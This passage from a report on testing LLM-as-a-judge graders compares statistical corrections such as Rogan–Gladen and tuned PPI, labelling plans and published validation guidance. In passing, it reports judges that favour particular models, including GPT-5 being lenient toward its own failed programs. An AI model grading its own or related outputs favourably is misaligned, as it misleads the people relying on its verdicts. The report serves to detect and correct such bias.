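Suppose the human labels are for answers from an older model that is right 70% of the time, while the new model is right 50% of the time. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 for both models. It passes 72% of the old model's answers and 60% of the new model's, so it overstates their accuracy by 2 and 10 points. Plain PPI subtracts 2 points from 60% and gives 58%. The tuned version relies more on the old model's labels and gives 63%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 50%, because it uses only the judge's two error rates, which are the same for both models. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations and cite it as the main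 reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen, even though it is less precise.

But the advantage depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on every model, and judges often don't. In the earlier example of uneven errors, the judge was more lenient towards the weaker model, B, and gave it 69% to model A's 66%. Correcting both scores with the specificity of 0.79 measured on the two models' answers together puts B ahead by about 70% to 65%. The correction divides the raw gap by 0.69, so B's false lead grows from 3 points to more than 4. Applying the same correction to both models can never restore the correct order.

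*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail with real models. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro biology questions, where Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows each method's estimate of that lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
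| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With shared labels, the correction made a wrong result much worse while showing little uncertainty. With separate labels, it was too imprecise to use. Only tuned PPI put Gemma ahead, and it exaggerated the lead, possibly because Fiedler divided the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once. These judges barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 and 1.18), so the tuned method relied almost entirely on the human labels. Gemma may have done unusually well on the labelled questions by chance.

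Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity plus specificity for each model and sharing labels only if the sums are similar. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the sums didn't differ significantly. The two models were practically level on the mathematics questions, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Tuned PPI with separate labels put the gap at about 1 point and couldn't rule out a tie. The check also needs labelled answers from every model, so it requires much of the labelling that sharing is meant to avoid.

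Since the main argument for the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it allows labels to be reused, tuned PPI with labels from each model's own answers is the safer default for comparing models. When the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. This is only a partial remedy because it corrects only for influences that researchers have measured.

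### When the error rates are known only within bounds

With few labels, estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be far off. A researcher may still be able to give a range for each, based on either earlier tests of the judge or the labels themselves. Shen and colleagues developed a method that uses such ranges.

The method picks the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity, within the allowed ranges, that makes the observed data most likely. The data include both the human-labelled items and the much larger set that only the judge has graded. By default, the ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled items, so they narrow as more items are labelled.

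If the judge in the example accepted 90 of 100 correct answers and rejected 70 of 100 incorrect ones, its sensitivity would be between about 0.86 and 0.93 and its specificity between 0.64 and 0.75. With a judged score of 60%, these ranges alone would put the true rate between 42% and 57%. The method narrows this range further by also using the human labels as a direct measurement of the true rate, which the Rogan–Gladen correction does not do.

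The ranges prevent implausible error-rate estimates when labels are scarce, but they introduce some bias if the judge's real error rates fall outside them. PPI avoids that bias, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. On simulated and real data, the new method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike, equivalent to having 10% more labels. A version with separate error rates for items on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to having 43% more labels. Both gains were largest when there were few labels.

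## Testing a judge before using it to compare models

A corrected score can be precise but misleading if the human labels behind it came from the wrong people or covered the wrong answers. Most of the work in testing a judge therefore comes before anyone calculates its agreement with human labels.

### Setting the standard

The evaluator must first decide whether the benchmark measures preference or correctness. GPT-4's praise for Vicuna's backwards account of interest rates would pass a test of preference but fail one of correctness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should define what they are measuring in advance. It also says they should justify automating the grading at all, because a team that takes automation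 for granted may measure whatever a machine can easily score.

The labellers then need to be competent to apply the chosen standard. Lay labels would have made the GPT-4 judge in Szymanski and colleagues' study look better at assessing diet advice than it was. RAND also says that judges' grades differ from experts', particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, where competent labellers are also expensive.

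At least two people, and preferably three, should label the same answers independently, without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts. Their agreement shows how well a judge could reasonably do. Kappa between the human labellers was 0.59 in the tutoring study and 0.88 in the fire-safety study, so a judge with a kappa of 0.6 would be about as good as a person at the first task and much worse at the second.

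### Choosing the answers to label

The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison. A test on other answers would have missed the German law judge's weakness on model-written solutions and GPT-5's leniency toward its own failed programs. For a paired comparison, Arawjo also requires people to label both models' answers to each sampled question, because the correction works on the difference between the two.

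Most labels should go to a random sample, because the corrections depend on one. But strong models get most questions right, so a random sample may contain few of the mistakes that decide a close comparison. The evaluator can add questions on which the judge gives the two models different verdicts, changes its verdict when the prompt changes, or disagrees with another judge. The judge errs more often on these added questions than in normal use, so the evaluator should either report their results separately or weight each group of questions by its true share.

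Researchers should test a judge on items they did not use to improve its prompt. Arawjo says that even looking informally at the disagreements and then making a small change to the prompt breaks this rule. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each giving the right verdict 80% of the time, with independent errors. If a researcher tries all of them on 50 items, luck alone will typically raise the best score to about 90%. If the correction uses that score, it will underestimate the judge's errors on all the other items.

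The International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It designed this split mainly for finding prompts that bring out a model's best performance. The split suits a judge poorly because it would leave only 60 to 90 of 300 labelled questions to measure the judge's errors. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. Tuning a judge on a few dozen items and testing it on the rest makes more sense.

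### Reporting errors and testing again

The results should show the judge's errors separately for each model and task, because pooled figures can hide uneven errors that reverse a ranking. A perfect result on a small sample can also be misleading. A judge that gets 10% of answers wrong will still match all 30 labels in a sample about one time in 24, and PPI would then treat it as flawless.

The evaluator should fix and record the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. The International Network adds the company that hosts the model to this list, because the same model can have different capabilities on different hosts. It also warns that outputs vary somewhat even at temperature 0, and recommends keeping the judge's full logs, without which nobody can later work out which verdicts changed.

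Companies can change a hosted model without announcing it. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and describe the results as a snapshot of that period. A simple check is to rerun the judge every month on a fixed set of answers. If more verdicts change between monthly runs than between same-day runs of the same prompt, the judge has probably changed.

A fixed set of answers can't reveal the drop in accuracy that Singh and colleagues found on newer models' answers, so each new model's answers need fresh human labels. Testing a new judge or prompt takes less work, because the existing human labels remain valid and only the judge has to grade the answers again.

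### A plan for two close models

Suppose a payroll company wants to know which of two models, A or B, more often answers its customers' questions correctly. It has 3,000 real questions, and both models answer all of them. The judge receives each answer with the relevant page of the company's documentation and marks the answer correct or incorrect.

Payroll specialists label both answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, 600 answers in all. Two specialists label each answer separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The specialists also label answers to 60 other questions for tuning the judge's prompt, and to 50 difficult questions chosen to expose particular faults in the judge, such as approving a wrong answer because it is well formatted.

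Before anyone sees a result, the company writes down what would disqualify the judge:

- The specialists' kappa with each other is below about 0.6. The standard is then too unclear to test a judge against.
- The judge's verdicts barely predict which model did better on a question. Arawjo's minimum is a squared correlation of 0.2, and here the company should calculate it on the difference between A and B.
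- Changing only the formatting of an answer changes the verdict clearly more often than repeating the same prompt does.

The second rule refers to the difference because a judge can be good at scoring each model but worse at telling them apart. Suppose A is truly right on 80% of questions and B on 76%, with exactly one of them right on 16%. If the judge grades 95% of correct answers and 95% of incorrect answers correctly, and its errors are independent, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true results is 0.73 for A alone but 0.57 for the difference between A and B. Much of what the judge detects is that some questions are hard for both models, which doesn't help to choose between them.

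With the 300 labelled questions alone, the gap between A and B has a margin of error of 4.5 points. Tuned PPI also uses the judge's verdicts on the other 2,700 questions, which reduces the margin to 3.1 points. A corrected lead of 4 points would then have an interval from 0.9 to 7.1, and the company could say that A is better on its customers' questions. A lead of 3 points would not be enough. Even if the true gap is 4 points, this plan would give a significant result only about 70% of the time.

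The same labels could not show that the judge is unbiased. They measure how far it favours one model over the other, but with a margin of error of 3.5 points, almost as large as the gap between the models. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 3,700 labelled questions, more than the company has. When the models are close, it is better to use the labels to correct the scores than to try to prove the judge unbiased. Fewer labels are enough when the gap is large. If A led by 20 points in the raw scores and 50 labelled questions showed no favouritism, with a margin of error of about 9 points, the company could trust the order.

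### What published guidance would catch

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Several organisations have since published advice, nearly all of which includes comparing the judge's grades with human grades.

Norman and colleagues offer the most concrete checklist, a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol". The evaluator reports kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, measures position bias by swapping the order of the answers, and repeats the judgments at least three times at temperature 0. The evaluator then tests the judge on at least two benchmarks, one of preference and one of correctness. Finally, if the judge's agreement with itself exceeds 0.95, the evaluator must confirm that its position bias is below 0.10.

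The protocol would detect Qwen 3 8B's consistent position bias but would be less useful for MiniMax M2.7, whose changed verdicts nearly cancelled out. The protocol also sets no minimum kappa and doesn't test for the preference for markdown that Soumik found.

An evaluator could also complete all five steps on public datasets, but could then miss a judge's poor performance on their own material. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but only 0.14 on the university chatbot's 43 answers about postponed exams. Even allowing for the small sample, the public results would not have alerted the university to this drop.

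Official guidance puts more weight on the actual task. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft called AI 800-2, which *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, describes as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network builds on that draft and says evaluators should validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, but it doesn't specify a sample size, a measure of agreement or a pass mark. The earlier example of uneven errors contradicts the Network's claim that using the same grader for every model ensures that differences in scores come from the answers rather than from how they are judged.

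The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, posted in July 2026, focuses on disclosure. It says evaluators should publish the judge's version and prompt, say how far people audited its verdicts, and declare any relationship with the model's developer. The institute suggests that human spot checks can catch and correct systematic errors, but doesn't say how many to do. It also asks for confidence intervals, giving the example of a model that scores 83 out of 100, with an interval from 74% to 89%.

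That interval covers only variation from the choice of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that standard intervals leave out variation from the prompt's wording, the temperature and the choice of judge. More data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a score that another judge might not have given.

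The UK AI Security Institute provides a way to look for favouritism. Its researchers Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one statistical model to human and judge scores together. In simplified form, the score that grader $g$ gives to model $m$ depends on

$$\beta_0 + \beta_g + \beta_m + \beta_{gm}$$

Here $\beta_g$ is the grader's leniency, $\beta_m$ is the model's quality, and $\beta_{gm}$ is any extra credit this grader gives this model. The last term is essential for close comparisons. In the example of uneven errors, people put A ahead by 5 points and the judge put B ahead by 3. Without that term, an analysis of equal numbers of human and judge verdicts would put A ahead by about 1 point. With many more judge verdicts than human ones, it would put B ahead.

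The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, and the intervals in its self-preference test still overlapped. It suggests treating a difference between graders as negligible only if the difference's whole interval falls within a narrow range around zero. This is a good rule because a small sample makes the test harder to pass. But the conventional range it cites, 0.18 either way on the log-odds scale, is about 4 percentage points for a model that is right 70% of the time. Two close models could differ by only that much, so the evaluator needs to set a narrower range.

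*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's three-part audit of October 2026. The team checks whether the judge gives the same output consistent scores, measures its agreement with experts after correcting for chance, and uses several judges, some of which may each score a single criterion. Google warns that a lenient judge can seem accurate when most answers are good, as happened with Zhang and Coston's judge.

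The third part is weaker. Google presents consensus between models as a way to spot problems without immediate human review, but the three models in the tutoring study agreed with each other and made the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This avoids counting one opinion several times, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that a correction based on a small set of human labels had a lower maximum error than any ensemble method tested.

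The table shows whether each approach would reveal five failures covered earlier.

| Failure | Norman and colleagues | International Network | Dubois, Coppock and colleagues | Google's audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves almost everything | Yes | Depends on the measure | Partly, as leniency | Yes |
| Verdict depends on answer order | Yes, unless changes cancel out | No specific test | Only with an added term | No specific test |
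| Judge favours one compared model | No | Asks for a bias check but gives no method | Yes | Only if another judge disagrees |
| Judge does well on public data but badly on the task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if experts label the team's own outputs |
| Judge changes after the test | No | Keeps records but sets no date for a retest | No | Partly, if another judge diverges |

None of the guidance sets a limit on how large a judge's remaining error can be before its ranking of models becomes unreliable. No general limit would work, because the acceptable error depends on the gap between the models, but the guidance could ask evaluators to compare the judge's error with that gap.

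### Does testing cost more than it saves?

Companies use judges to avoid paying people to grade answers, but this procedure brings back much of that expense. In the payroll example, suppose each label takes three minutes and the two specialists disagree on 8% of answers. Labelling all three sets of questions would take about 85 hours. Without a judge, the specialists could get the same precision by labelling about 620 questions, which would take about 129 hours, so the judge saves about a third of their time.

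Later comparisons take less labeling time. If A is next compared with a model C, the labels on A's answers are still valid because those answers haven't changed, so the specialists only have to label C's answers to the same 300 questions. That takes about 31 hours, compared with about 65 without a judge. Using A's labels to estimate the judge's errors on C would save even more time, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on both models' answers.

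The company can also reduce the number of labels it needs by focusing on the questions where the judge gives A and B different verdicts, which are about 22% of the total in this example. On the rest, exactly one model is right only about 2% of the time. If the specialists use half their labels on that 22%, choose questions at random within each group and weight the results by each group's share of all questions, they need to label only about 210 questions instead of 300. They can't skip the second group, because it contains the differences that the judge missed.

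Checks that take little effort can rule out bad judges before any expert starts work. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared three local judges with two commercial ones, and tested for favouritism towards related models. They found cut-off answers from one of the coaching models, and one judge's hallucination warnings that no other judge supported.

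DeShong and colleagues' rule for keeping a local judge is too generous. A local judge passes if there is no detectable difference between its agreement with the commercial judges and their agreement with each other, and a difference is harder to detect with less data. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the judges equivalent, and that judges can agree and still be wrong. They propose a final comparison with experts but haven't carried it out.

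### When to use a program or people

A program should check any requirement it can test exactly, because it costs almost nothing to run and applies the same test to every model. The International Network asks evaluators to consider this option, along with how complex the outputs are, before choosing a judge.

People should do all the grading when the set of answers is small. If the payroll company had only 300 questions, its specialists would have to label nearly all the answers to test the judge, leaving the judge almost nothing to grade. Arawjo also recommends labelling by hand when people don't agree well on the standard. More careful instructions may help, but if qualified people still disagree, the benchmark's developers should report how opinions divide instead of having a judge choose one.

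Human review also makes sense when a single missed error could do serious harm. A judge that catches 95% of dangerous medical advice may be good enough to compare two models' average scores, but it would still miss one dangerous answer in 20.
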